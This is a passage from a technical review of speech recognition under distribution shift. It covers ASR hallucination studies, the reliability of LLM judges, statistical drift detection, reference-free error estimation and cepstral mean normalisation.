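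Newer speaker verification systems do very well on the familiar VoxCeleb1 test but much worse under other conditions. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) cite a recent system with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1. They tested 18 public models on 26 sets of recordings. Distant microphones, changes of channel or device, short recordings and overlapping speakers each gave an average EER between 15.5% and 17.6%.

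Those averages don't measure the effect of the channel alone, as Shangguan and colleagues stress, because the recordings also differ in language and speaking style. For example, of two models with the same design, the one trained on VoxCeleb had an EER of 6.5% on the test with noise and echoes and 17.9% on the test across channels and devices, while the one trained on a Chinese corpus had 23.5% and 14.5%. The noisy recordings are in English and the recordings for the device test are in Mandarin, so each model may have done better in the language it was trained on. The results therefore don't establish that the first model is robust to rooms or the second to microphones.

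## Invented words in transcripts of shifted speech

Distorted speech can make a recogniser write fluent text that has no basis in the audio. Researchers call this a hallucination. Someone who reads only the transcript may have no reason to doubt the invented text.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 clips from earnings calls and mark the hallucinations in seven recognisers' transcripts. The annotators looked for text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio and labelled repeated phrases separately. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes fluent invented text from loops, empty transcripts and garbled text.

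| Error | What the speaker said | Transcript | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic error | he was searching for him everywhere | they were shouting for him everywhere | Tay and colleagues |
| Hallucination | ripped ocean jumper | Thank you. | Atwany and colleagues |
| Looping | large areas further north are quite sparsely populated | large areas further further further (and so on) | Sayed and colleagues |
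| Omission | please turn the kitchen light off | please turn the light | Made-up example |

Phonetic errors and hallucinations aren't always easy to distinguish. Sayed and colleagues used a language model to judge transcripts, and it labelled one a hallucination in which "dinosaur" became "diamond sword". The two sound similar, so this is probably a phonetic error by the HALAS definition. WER doesn't separate the categories either. HALAS contains hallucinations in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%, or one error per sixteen words.

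### Why a decoder invents text

A decoder chooses words using both the sound and its expectations about text. For two possible transcripts $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{sound})}{P(B\mid\text{sound})}=\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid A)}{P(\text{sound}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The ratio of sound probabilities is the acoustic evidence, and $P(A)/P(B)$ is the expectation. Suppose $A$ is the correct transcript, "ripped ocean jumper", and $B$ is "thank you", which is 10,000 times as common in the training transcripts. In a clear recording, the sound might be a million times as probable under $A$ as under $B$, which makes $A$ 100 times as probable as $B$ overall. If distortion reduces the acoustic ratio to 100, $B$ becomes 100 times as probable as $A$.

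Real decoders learn to combine the two influences rather than multiplying them explicitly, and they output one token at a time. Once a decoder has output "thank", that word makes "you" very likely to come next, even if the audio gives little support for it. A single wrong word can therefore lead to a whole fluent phrase.

The acoustic ratio can fall because the shift removes information from the signal or because the signal no longer matches the training data. If the information is gone, "thank you" may even be the best available guess. But training transcripts presumably seldom mark speech as unclear, so the decoder gets little training in doing anything except guessing.

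In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found signs of this mechanism in a small speech-input language model. The deeper layers attended more to the audio for ordinary words, but every layer attended overwhelmingly to text for invented ones.

They also switched off parts of the network and measured how much the probability of each invented word changed. Switching off self-attention, which brings in information from the audio and the earlier text, had the largest effect. But they measured this only for invented words, and switching off self-attention would surely disrupt correct words too. The attention pattern is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than this experiment.

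A CTC model usually fails differently because it doesn't use its own earlier output to choose the next letter. When the acoustic evidence is weak, it tends to output blanks or similar-sounding letters, so words go missing or are misspelt. Its encoder can still learn to favour common letter sequences, and adding a separate language model strengthens that bias.

Sayed and colleagues compared a CTC model with a transducer on 10,058 English recordings from WildASR, most of them distorted. A simple rule flagged transcripts that differed greatly from the reference, most of them because they shared no four consecutive words with it. A language-model judge confirmed that 1 of the 185 flagged CTC transcripts and 8 of the 116 flagged transducer transcripts contained fluent invented text. Among unflagged transcripts, it found invented text in none of the 700 sampled from the CTC model and 2 of the 700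 sampled from the transducer.

Scaled up to all the recordings, the transducer's results imply about 36 inventions, or 0.4% of transcripts. The counts are small and the two models had partly different training data, so the comparison is only weak evidence that CTC produces fewer inventions. The results are much stronger evidence against using the rule to detect hallucinations, because most of the transcripts it flagged contained ordinary errors in short sentences.

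Losing information from the audio is also not enough by itself to make a model invent fluent text. When Sayed and colleagues bypassed the last block of each encoder, the CTC model mostly wrote garbled fragments such as "deonateed air li he gter", and the transducer mostly looped. The judge found no fluent invention in 354 outputs from this and related experiments. A transducer's small prediction network may not learn word patterns well enough to produce a plausible sentence from such badly damaged input.

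Transducers do hallucinate on natural speech, though. In HALAS, NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT transducer hallucinated on 33.7% of the clips and Whisper-large-v3 on 23.8%. These rates are far above normal because Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Parakeet's ten most common invented phrases made up 83% of its hallucinations, and "you", "thank you" and "okay" were common in all seven models. A decoder would be expected to produce stock phrases like these when the acoustic evidence is weak.

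### Twenty recognisers under natural and artificial shifts

Atwany and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 20 recognisers on samples of up to 1,000 recordings from each of a range of datasets. They measured the hallucination error rate (HER), which is the percentage of utterances that contain a hallucination:

$$\text{HER}=100\times\frac{\text{utterances with a hallucination}}{\text{all utterances}}$$

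The table compares Whisper-large-v3 with a HuBERT model that uses CTC. The two have the same WER on LibriSpeech.

| Speech | Whisper WER (%) | Whisper HER (%) | HuBERT WER (%) | HuBERT HER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Corporate earnings calls | 3.4 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Online video conversations | 15.5 | 7.9 | 21.3 | 2.4 |
| Supreme Court speech | 18.8 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
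| Mock medical consultations | 19.2 | 4.5 | 32.2 | 12.0 |
| Smartphone recordings at home | 32.4 | 15.8 | 58.5 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 33.3 | 49.8 | 109.8 | 100.0 |

WER alone doesn't predict hallucination well. Whisper has almost the same WER on court speech and medical consultations, but its HER is more than three times as high on court speech.

Atwany and colleagues conclude that encoder-only models such as HuBERT hallucinate less relative to their total errors, because their ratio of HER to WER is generally lower. But the ratio also falls when a model makes more ordinary errors. On the home recordings, HuBERT's ratio is half Whisper's, mainly because its WER is nearly twice as high. The video conversations support the conclusion better, since HuBERT's HER there is less than a third of Whisper's.

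The artificial shifts included white noise, time stretching by factors of 0.9 to 1.1, and random pitch shifts of up to two semitones. A two-semitone shift keeps the average man's voice within the ordinary male range, yet pitch shifts and time stretching raised HER by about 242% in Whisper and SeamlessM4T. WER rose by the same proportion, which suggests that these changes caused more errors in general rather than hallucinations in particular. In wav2vec 2.0, HER rose by only 50%.

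#### How reliable is the judge?

GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, classified the transcripts for hallucinations. It compared each transcript with the reference, without the audio, and labelled it "hallucination error", "non-hallucination error" or "no error". The prompt included two examples of each label. It also counted significant changes of meaning as hallucinations, so a misheard word that reversed an instruction could be labelled a hallucination.

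Atwany and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o mini, with people on 500 transcripts, mostly with a WER above 60%. Two people agreed on 71% of the transcripts, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person on 60%. These figures include agreement by chance. If there were only two labels and each rater used them equally often, random answers would agree half the time.

A later test against human annotators was less favourable. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the same instructions and Whisper-large-v3 transcripts from HALAS. It flagged 62.6% of the transcripts in which annotators found hallucinations, but annotators found hallucinations in only 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged. At these rates, GPT-4o mini flags about twice as many transcripts as the annotators do. HER is therefore a rough measure, though the overcount may differ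 on other datasets because HALAS contains many short, difficult clips.

### What the correlation of 0.91 measures

Atwany and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the rise in HER and the size of the distribution shift from LibriSpeech. They measure the shift with central moment discrepancy, which Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives it in this form:

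$$\operatorname{cmd}_m(p,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\big\|c_j(p)-c_j(q)\big\|_2$$

Here $c_1$ is the mean, $c_2$ describes the spread around it, and higher terms describe further features of the distribution's shape. The $a_j$ are weights. The formula that Atwany and colleagues print contains only means:

$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|\mathbb E[h_l^s]-\mathbb E[h_l^t]\big\|_2^2$$

The printed formula compares the average activation $h_l$ in each of $L$ layers for source speech $s$ and target speech $t$. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often on audiobooks, and −3 or 3 equally often on telephone calls. The mean is zero in both cases, so the formula gives a shift of zero, even though the variance rises from 1 to 9.

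Their software may have included the covariance that the printed formula omits, and the omission may matter little in practice. In the E-BATS comparison of clean and noisy speech, the mean contributed far more to the distance than the covariance did. But if the correlation was calculated with the printed formula, it shows only that hallucination rises with the difference between average activations.

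The more serious problem is that each data point is a whole dataset. The air-traffic recordings differ from audiobooks in vocabulary and channel, and their speakers are not native English speakers. The medical consultations have specialist terms, a range of accents and spontaneous speech. Any of these differences could increase both the measured shift and the number of hallucinations. If the activations came from SONAR, the sentence encoder that the study uses to map its datasets, a change of topic alone could increase the distance, because SONAR represents meaning.

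The correlation of 0.91 is also based on only 12 datasets, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.70 to 0.97, even if they are treated as a random sample. WER correlated with the measured shift almost as strongly as HER did, so HER's correlation may mostly reflect how difficult each dataset is. Altering one set of recordings by increasing amounts would remove the differences in topic and accent between datasets.

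### Noise between the words

Tay and colleagues added noise gaps to speech in WildASR to test whether long pauses provoke hallucinations, keeping the words and speakers the same. The gaps raised the average WER from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation, but by only 2.5 points on read English. The noise doesn't cover any speech, so mismatch with the training data probably explains nearly all of the increase.

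In Japanese and Korean conversation, the average error rates reached 138.7% and 140.5%, so insertions must account for at least 38.7 and 40.5 points. The English rate is below 100%, which is possible without any insertions. The problem affects more than one system, as even Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps across the four languages.

Recording length may explain much of the difference between conversation and read speech. The published durations and sample counts imply that the English conversation clips average about 2.2 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the read sentences. Five gaps would cut a 2.2-second clip into pieces averaging less than 0.4 seconds, or about one word each. In a read sentence, the pieces would average 1.7 seconds, leaving much more context around each word.

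A 2.2-second clip might contain six words, so an increase of 67.7 points means about four extra errors. One invented sentence could cause this, but so could misrecognising most of the real words. Noise gaps raised the WER of Sayed and colleagues' CTC model on read sentences from 7.9% to 17.3%, even though the model almost never invented fluent text. Insertions therefore probably explain some of the English increase, but only separate counts of insertions, deletions and substitutions could show how much.

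### Reducing and flagging hallucinations

Yan and colleagues tried to make their language model rely more on the audio by adding cross-attention layers that read the audio separately from the text, and a gate that uses CTC output to indicate when words occur. On LibriSpeech, insertions fell from 3.69% to 0.74% of reference words, while substitutions rose from 4.78% to 5.20%.

Their reported hallucination rate also fell, from 52.0% to 8.7%, but these figures don't fit their definition of the rate, which is hallucinated words divided by reference words. They count hallucinated words as a kind of insertion, so the hallucination rate can't exceed the insertion rate of 3.69%. The figures may instead be the share of insertions that are hallucinations.

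This affects their finding that the rate rose from 8.7% to 12.8% when they used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters instead of 135 million. If the rate is a share of insertions, it could rise simply because the larger model makes fewer ordinary insertions. Atwany and colleagues found that larger Whisper models generally hallucinate in fewer utterances, though the improvement levels off.

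Another approach changes Whisper's internal vectors while it runs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) identified encoder features associated with the text Whisper produces for non-speech sounds, then shifted them in the opposite direction. For Whisper-large-v3, the share of non-speech clips that passed the model's own speech filter fell from 86.9% to 27.3%.

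The change also raised error rates sharply, especially for speech that was already difficult. WER rose from 2.1% to 3.7% on LibriSpeech's "clean" part and from 4.0% to 7.6% on its "other" part. On the Mandarin corpus AISHELL-1, the character error rate rose from 10.5% to 66.2%. Changing only the last encoder layer gave almost the same reduction, to 29.0%, with smaller increases in error. WER was 2.4% on "clean" and 4.9% on "other", but the AISHELL-1 character error rate was still 39.3%.

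Aparin and colleagues also cite better results from Calm-Whisper, a method that retrains a few of the decoder's attention heads. It reduced the rate from 96.0% to 15.5% on a set of urban sounds and barely changed WER on LibriSpeech. Both methods target sounds without speech, so these results don't establish that either would stop Whisper from inventing words when transcribing distorted speech.

Software can also flag suspect transcripts for a person to check. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small network to detect hallucinations from Whisper's decoder vectors, without a reference transcript. On the HALAS test clips, it found 66.7% of the hallucinated transcripts, and 58.1% of its flags were correct. It did far better than a detector built on Whisper's own confidence values.

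Most of the detector's flags would probably be wrong in ordinary use, because hallucinations are much rarer there than in HALAS. If 1% of transcripts contained a hallucination and the detector otherwise performed as it did on HALAS, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A person would have to check about 91 of every 1,000 transcripts to find six or seven hallucinations, and would still miss three or four.

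## Detecting a shift without transcripts

A company that runs a recogniser usually has thousands of new recordings and no correct transcripts, so it can't calculate WER. It can still ask whether the incoming sound as a whole has changed, whether one recording is unusual, and whether the recogniser's transcript of one recording is wrong. These are different questions, though people often treat them as the same, and their answers can differ, as these made-up cases from a call centre show.

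| Case | Has the distribution changed? | Is this recording unusual? | Is this transcript wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of women among callers rises from 20% to 50%, and one of them orders a lamp | Yes | No | No |
| A four-year-old rings once in a year of adult calls and says "hello" | No | Yes | No |
| A man on a clear line gives a rare surname, and the recogniser writes a common one | No | No | Yes |
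| A new phone system removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and "seat" comes out as "feet" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Comparing batches of recordings

The simplest test compares the average of one measurement, such as f0, with its known average in the training data. If $d$ is the change in standard deviations, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

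utterances. For half a standard deviation this gives 31.4, so 32 utterances are enough. With the Sydney averages for men, that means detecting a rise from 115 to about 126 Hz. If the old average is itself an estimate from a batch of the same size, each batch needs 63.

These utterances have to be independent, but utterances from the same caller are correlated. If each caller contributes eight utterances whose f0 values have a correlation of 0.8, the number required grows by a factor of $1+7\times0.8=6.6$, to 208 utterances from 26 callers.

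With a very large batch, such as 10,000 independent utterances, the same test can detect a change of 0.6 Hz, which is unlikely to affect any recogniser. A team that runs the test every day at the 5% level will also get about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes.

A test of averages can't detect a change that leaves the average where it was. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

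$$Z=\sup_z|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

Software can run one KS test on each feature in a 768-feature vector from inside a network. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, it can apply the Bonferroni correction and report a shift only if at least one p-value is below 5% divided by 768.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that is 1 for two identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$. For $m$ old vectors $x_i$ and $n$ new vectors $x'_i$, the estimate is

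$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(x'_i,x'_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j)}{mn}$$

This is the average similarity within the old batch, plus that within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between them. The earlier activation, which is −1 or 1 on audiobooks and −3 or 3 on telephone calls, has the same mean on both. But with $\sigma=4$ and many recordings, the three averages are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.19, so the squared MMD is about 0.80.

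To test whether an MMD value could be due to chance, software pools the two batches, randomly reassigns the labels "old" and "new" many times, and counts how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large as the original. Other distances, such as central moment discrepancy or the Fréchet distance in *E-BATS*, need a similar procedure before anyone can use them to flag a shift.

Computing MMD takes time proportional to the square of the sample size, though faster approximations exist (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*). Monitoring usually compares a large reference set with a small new batch, but much of the theory assumes equal sample sizes. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the theory so that users don't have to discard reference data to make the sizes equal.

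A third method is to train a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones, as Ben-David and colleagues do to estimate their divergence, and test it on recordings it wasn't trained on. If the test set has equal numbers of each, guessing gets 50% right on average. If the classifier gets 61 out of 100 right, the difference between the batches is significant at the 5% level.

#### How often these tests succeed

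*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared all three methods on two sets of small images, using noise, rotations, missing classes and other shifts. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
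| KS tests on raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The method that performs best on average uses the outputs of the model already in service, but that average covers both easy and hard cases. With 100 images, the method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect.

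Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the image classifier remained as accurate as before. The tests even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes lean slightly differently in each.

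To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the old-or-new classifier most confidently classified as new, obtained their correct labels, and measured the original model's accuracy on them. This makes good use of a small labelling budget, but accuracy may be lower on these images than on the whole batch.

Batch monitoring of speech has so far concentrated on detectors of synthetic voices. In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) compared the distribution of each dimension of three detectors' vectors with that of a 2019 reference set. Speech from newer synthesis systems tended to lie further from the reference. Yet the largest detector had a 0% error rate on all twelve systems in one test set, so here too the shift grew without causing errors.

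The choice of distance mattered little, since KS and two alternatives correlated above 0.8 with one another. But the study compared synthetic speech only with other synthetic speech, so the method requires knowing which recordings are synthetic. A deployed monitor would receive both real and synthetic speech, and would also register a change in the proportion of synthetic speech as a shift.

### Checking one recording

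A single recording is too little for a two-sample test, but software can measure the properties that signal changes affect.

| Property | Measurement | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Share of energy above 4,000 Hz | A sentence with few hissing sounds has little energy there anyway |
| Pitch | f0, from how often the waveform repeats | Whispers have no f0, and trackers sometimes report half or double the true value |
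| Noise | Level during speech compared with level in pauses | Noise may start or stop with the speech |
| Echo | Early sound energy compared with late | Software has to guess the room's response from the speech |
| Clipping | Share of samples stuck at one extreme value | A codec applied afterwards blurs the flat tops |
| Overall quality | A predicted listener rating, such as DNSMOS | A pleasant sound may still lack evidence about the words |

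The usual measure of echo is C50, the ratio in decibels of the energy that arrives in the first 50 milliseconds to the energy that arrives later. If echoes die away evenly and the direct sound isn't unusually strong, C50 is about 7 decibels for an RT60 of 0.4 seconds and about −3 decibels for 1.6 seconds. A team that has measured the P90 elbow for its recogniser can use that elbow to set the alarm threshold.

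Such measurements help identify what went wrong. For example, an engineer who finds empty upper bands knows to look for a telephone codec. The measurements are less reliable for predicting errors. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper made more errors on speech that a separation model had cleaned than on the original noisy audio, in both Bengali and English.

#### Distance from the training recordings

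Instead of choosing properties in advance, software can measure how far a recording's feature vector $z$ lies from the training vectors. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the features normally vary together:

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. Suppose f0 and average formant frequency have a correlation of 0.9 among the training speakers. A voice that is two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A voice with f0 two standard deviations above average and formants two below has a distance of 8.9, because high-pitched voices almost never have such low formants. Checking each measurement separately would not distinguish the two voices.

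Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, applied this to vectors of 1,024 features. They measured each recording's distance from the genuine training speech and from the synthetic training speech, and set a limit for each at the 95th percentile of the training distances. The monitor sends a recording to a human reviewer if its distances exceed both limits or neither.

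With the monitor, detectors automatically accepted fewer than 1% of fakes in every test, compared with as many as 62% before. Much of this drop came from accepting few recordings of any kind. Detectors trained on the ASVspoof 5 benchmark raised alerts on 78% and 81% of its test recordings. Prokeš and colleagues point out that these recordings are not really familiar, because they contain new speakers, attacks and codecs. Setting the limit using held-out recordings instead of training recordings would probably have reduced the alerts.

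The alerts also tracked errors poorly. One detector trained on the 2019 benchmark had an equal error rate of 1.4% there and 17.5% on ASVspoof 5, but its alert rate was almost the same on both, at 21% and 20%. On recordings collected from the internet, its equal error rate was lower than on ASVspoof 5, at 7.3%, but its alert rate was 58%.

Their estimate of $\Sigma$ may be one reason. With so many features, the plain estimate is unstable, so they replaced 90% of it with a matrix that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. In the two-voice example, this changes the distances from 2.1 and 8.9 to 2.7 and 3.0, which removes almost all the advantage over an ordinary distance.

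Mahalanobis distance can also fail on filtered signals. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found it worse than chance at detecting high-pass filtered brain recordings. Perhaps filtering removes some normal variation and leaves the vectors closer to the training average than those from unfiltered recordings. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with band-limited speech.

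### Estimating errors without a reference

A recogniser assigns a probability to each token it could write next. The highest of these is its confidence, and the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens $v$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. (Some adaptation methods train the model to lower this number on new recordings.)

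A model's confidence distinguishes correct tokens from wrong ones fairly well when the speech resembles its training data. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026), a model trained and tested on LibriSpeech gave a randomly chosen correct token a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time.

Heavy noise makes confidence much less useful. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to 400 sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized Whisper model. When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels stronger than the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. The confidence threshold that misclassified equal shares of right and wrong tokens misclassified 28.8% of each. If the scores for right and wrong tokens follow bell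 curves of equal width, that corresponds to about 79% on the LibriSpeech measure. Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before calculating these figures.

They then trained a small network to lower the confidence of suspect tokens. This reduced confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6% of tokens, but the misclassification rate fell only to 27.8%. Confidence matched accuracy more closely on average, but it was not much better at identifying wrong words. Token scores also cannot flag words that the recogniser left out.

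#### From confidence to an error rate

For a whole batch, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn confidence into an estimated error rate. They choose a threshold $t$ on labelled recordings from the old setting so that the share of outputs below it equals the known error rate. The estimate for the new setting is the share of outputs below the same threshold:

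$$P_{\text{train}}(c<t)=\text{error}_{\text{train}},\qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{use}}=P_{\text{use}}(c<t)$$

One method estimates a recogniser's error rate from its confidence scores, using a threshold set on familiar speech. If 5% of the words are wrong on familiar speech and 5% have a confidence below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 14% of words on telephone calls fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate for those calls is 14%. The estimate is exact only when as many wrong words fall above the threshold as correct words fall below it. Noise that produces confident errors would tend to make the estimate too low. On images and text, Garg and colleagues found the method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

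Disagreement with a second recogniser is further evidence of a shift, since two systems rarely make identical mistakes on difficult speech. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2025) applies this to all-day recordings from microphones worn by small children. Its classifiers predict whether Whisper's transcript of an adult's utterance will have a WER below 30%, using inputs that include disagreement between a small and a large Whisper model, confidence, and estimates of noise and echo.

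The classifiers kept 30% of the speech, which had a mean WER of 16%, compared with 51% for the full set. About 81% of the selected utterances met the target, but the classifiers rejected 39% of all the utterances that met it. A stricter setting reduced the WER to 6% but kept only 8% of the speech.

The noise and echo estimates added nothing once the other inputs were included. They may still carry information, but disagreement and confidence presumably already reflect any harm the noise and echo did. Kocharov and colleagues didn't test bandwidth, clipping or f0.

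Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) estimate the WER itself in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*. They compare a recogniser's transcript with that of another strong recogniser and, using SONAR vectors, with the audio. A regression model trained on datasets with reference transcripts then estimates the number of errors from both comparisons. The table gives actual and estimated WER for four of the 41 recognisers on unfamiliar datasets.

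| Recogniser | Noisy LibriSpeech (%) | Medical consultations (%) | Air-traffic control (%) | Accented parliamentary speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.6, estimated 5.9 | 18.7, estimated 12.0 | 64.7, estimated 73.9 | 19.2, estimated 18.1 |
| Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 3.4, estimated 6.0 | 13.5, estimated 13.2 | 28.3, estimated 35.7 | 17.9, estimated 10.2 |
| Canary 1B | 4.1, estimated 6.4 | 16.2, estimated 13.4 | 30.4, estimated 35.5 | 23.2, estimated 12.1 |
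| HuBERT XL | 6.8, estimated 8.3 | 31.1, estimated 32.9 | 46.7, estimated 53.0 | 21.8, estimated 27.7 |

The estimates are easily accurate enough to show that air-traffic speech is far harder to recognise than noisy audiobooks, but not to choose between strong models. On the medical consultations, Whisper has a lower estimated WER than Parakeet but a much higher actual WER. This may be because the second recogniser made some of the same mistakes as Whisper, so they were counted as correct.

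Waheed and colleagues' estimates miss the true value by 11.1 points for Canary on accented speech (their text gives 1.1) and by 98 points for one speech-input language model, although they say the estimates always fall within ten points. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the second recogniser. Without it, the average mistake in the estimated number of errors rose from 1.07 to 3.33 words, while leaving out the SONAR comparison made no real difference.

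In *Read What You Hear*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid a second recogniser by running the problem in reverse. A text-to-speech model calculates how probable the recorded sound would be if someone had read the transcript aloud:

$$\text{READ}=-\sum_t\log P(\text{sound}_t\mid\text{transcript},\ \text{sound}_{<t})$$

This score reflects the acoustic evidence from the earlier Bayes' rule example, without the preference for common phrases. If the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper", the transcript "thank you" should get a high score, meaning a poor fit, however common the phrase is. The score also rises at the point in the recording where the text stops matching the audio, which helps to locate the error.

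Li and colleagues used the score to choose among Whisper's five best transcripts of each utterance. On Switchboard calls, this reduced the WER from 15.0% to 11.9%, while always choosing the best transcript would have given 10.5%. On VCTK, a noisy corpus, the WER fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%, and the best possible choices would have given 6.1%. The score is better suited to comparing transcripts of one recording than to comparing recordings, because an unusual voice could make the audio improbable even when the transcript is correct.

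Estimating WER from the audio alone is less precise. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) does this for speech that software has separated from other voices, with an average error of 14 to 17 percentage points.

### When only transcripts can settle it

A monitor that uses only the audio, the training data and the model cannot always estimate the error rate correctly. Suppose every recording of "seat" or "feet" now arrives with a weak hiss, and the recogniser transcribes each one as "feet". If all the callers are saying "feet", the error rate is zero. If 60% of the recordings are of "seat" and a filter has removed its strong hiss, the error rate is 60%. The recogniser receives the same inputs in both cases, so the monitor must give the same result in both and be wrong in at least one.

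Here the monitor could at least detect that strong hisses had disappeared. There would be no such clue if a client switched from "gonna" to "going to". *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this kind of conditional shift on tabular data by swapping the class labels. Accuracy collapsed, but the monitor's alarm rate did not rise above its usual false-alarm rate.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine the new accuracy only if they, together with some assumption, determine the new $p(y\mid x)$. Using the classifier's confidence doesn't remove this requirement, because confidence is calculated from the same inputs.

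Different assumptions can also give different error estimates from the same recordings. Suppose "kitchen" sounds like "kitchen" 90% of the time and like "chicken" 10% of the time, and the reverse is true for "chicken". In training, 20% of the words are "kitchen" and the rest are "chicken". The recogniser writes whichever word it hears, so its error rate is 10%. The share of words that sound like "kitchen" then rises from 26% to 74%. If this is label shift, people are saying "kitchen" more often, and the error rate is still 10%. If it is covariate shift, a word that sounds like "kitchen" is still "chicken" 31% of the time, as in training, and the error rate rises to 23%.

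Under covariate shift, a team can estimate the new error rate with the importance weights described earlier. Under label shift, it can do a similar calculation with word frequencies. Speech teams can often do better by finding out what happened to the signal. If they know that callers now use a particular codec, they can pass old recordings through it and score the model's output against the transcripts they already have. This assumes that callers otherwise speak as before.

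Without such knowledge, a small random sample of new transcripts is the most dependable check. If each word is scored as right or wrong and errors are independent, about 185 words are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as in the f0 example. Errors cluster within recordings, so more words are needed in practice. Even if clustering triples the number to 555, that is less than four minutes of speech at 150 words a minute.

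## Correcting the signal or its features before recognition

When a new microphone, a telephone line or a child's voice raises the error rate, a team can try to undo the change before the sound reaches the recogniser. If the change has an inverse, applying it exactly would solve the problem, but software usually has to estimate the inverse from the recording itself. A correction can remove the mismatch with the training data but can't restore lost information, and a poor correction increases the mismatch and loses more information.

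### Subtracting the average

The simplest correction undoes a fixed filter, such as a microphone's frequency response, which adds a constant $c_b$ to log-mel band $b$ in every frame. If $s_t(b)$ is the log energy of the original speech in frame $t$, the recording contains $y_t(b)=s_t(b)+c_b$. Its average over time is $\bar y(b)=\bar s(b)+c_b$, and subtracting this average removes the constant:

$$y_t(b)-\bar y(b)=s_t(b)-\bar s(b)$$

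The method requires no knowledge of the microphone. In their handbook chapter *Environmental Robustness*, Droppo and Acero advise engineers to consider it before any other normalisation. They call it cepstral mean normalisation because older recognisers applied it to the cepstrum, a linear transform of the log spectrum in which the algebra is the same. Many systems subtract a single average for the whole training set, but this does not correct for the microphone, because it subtracts the same amount from every recording and leaves the differences between microphones unchanged.

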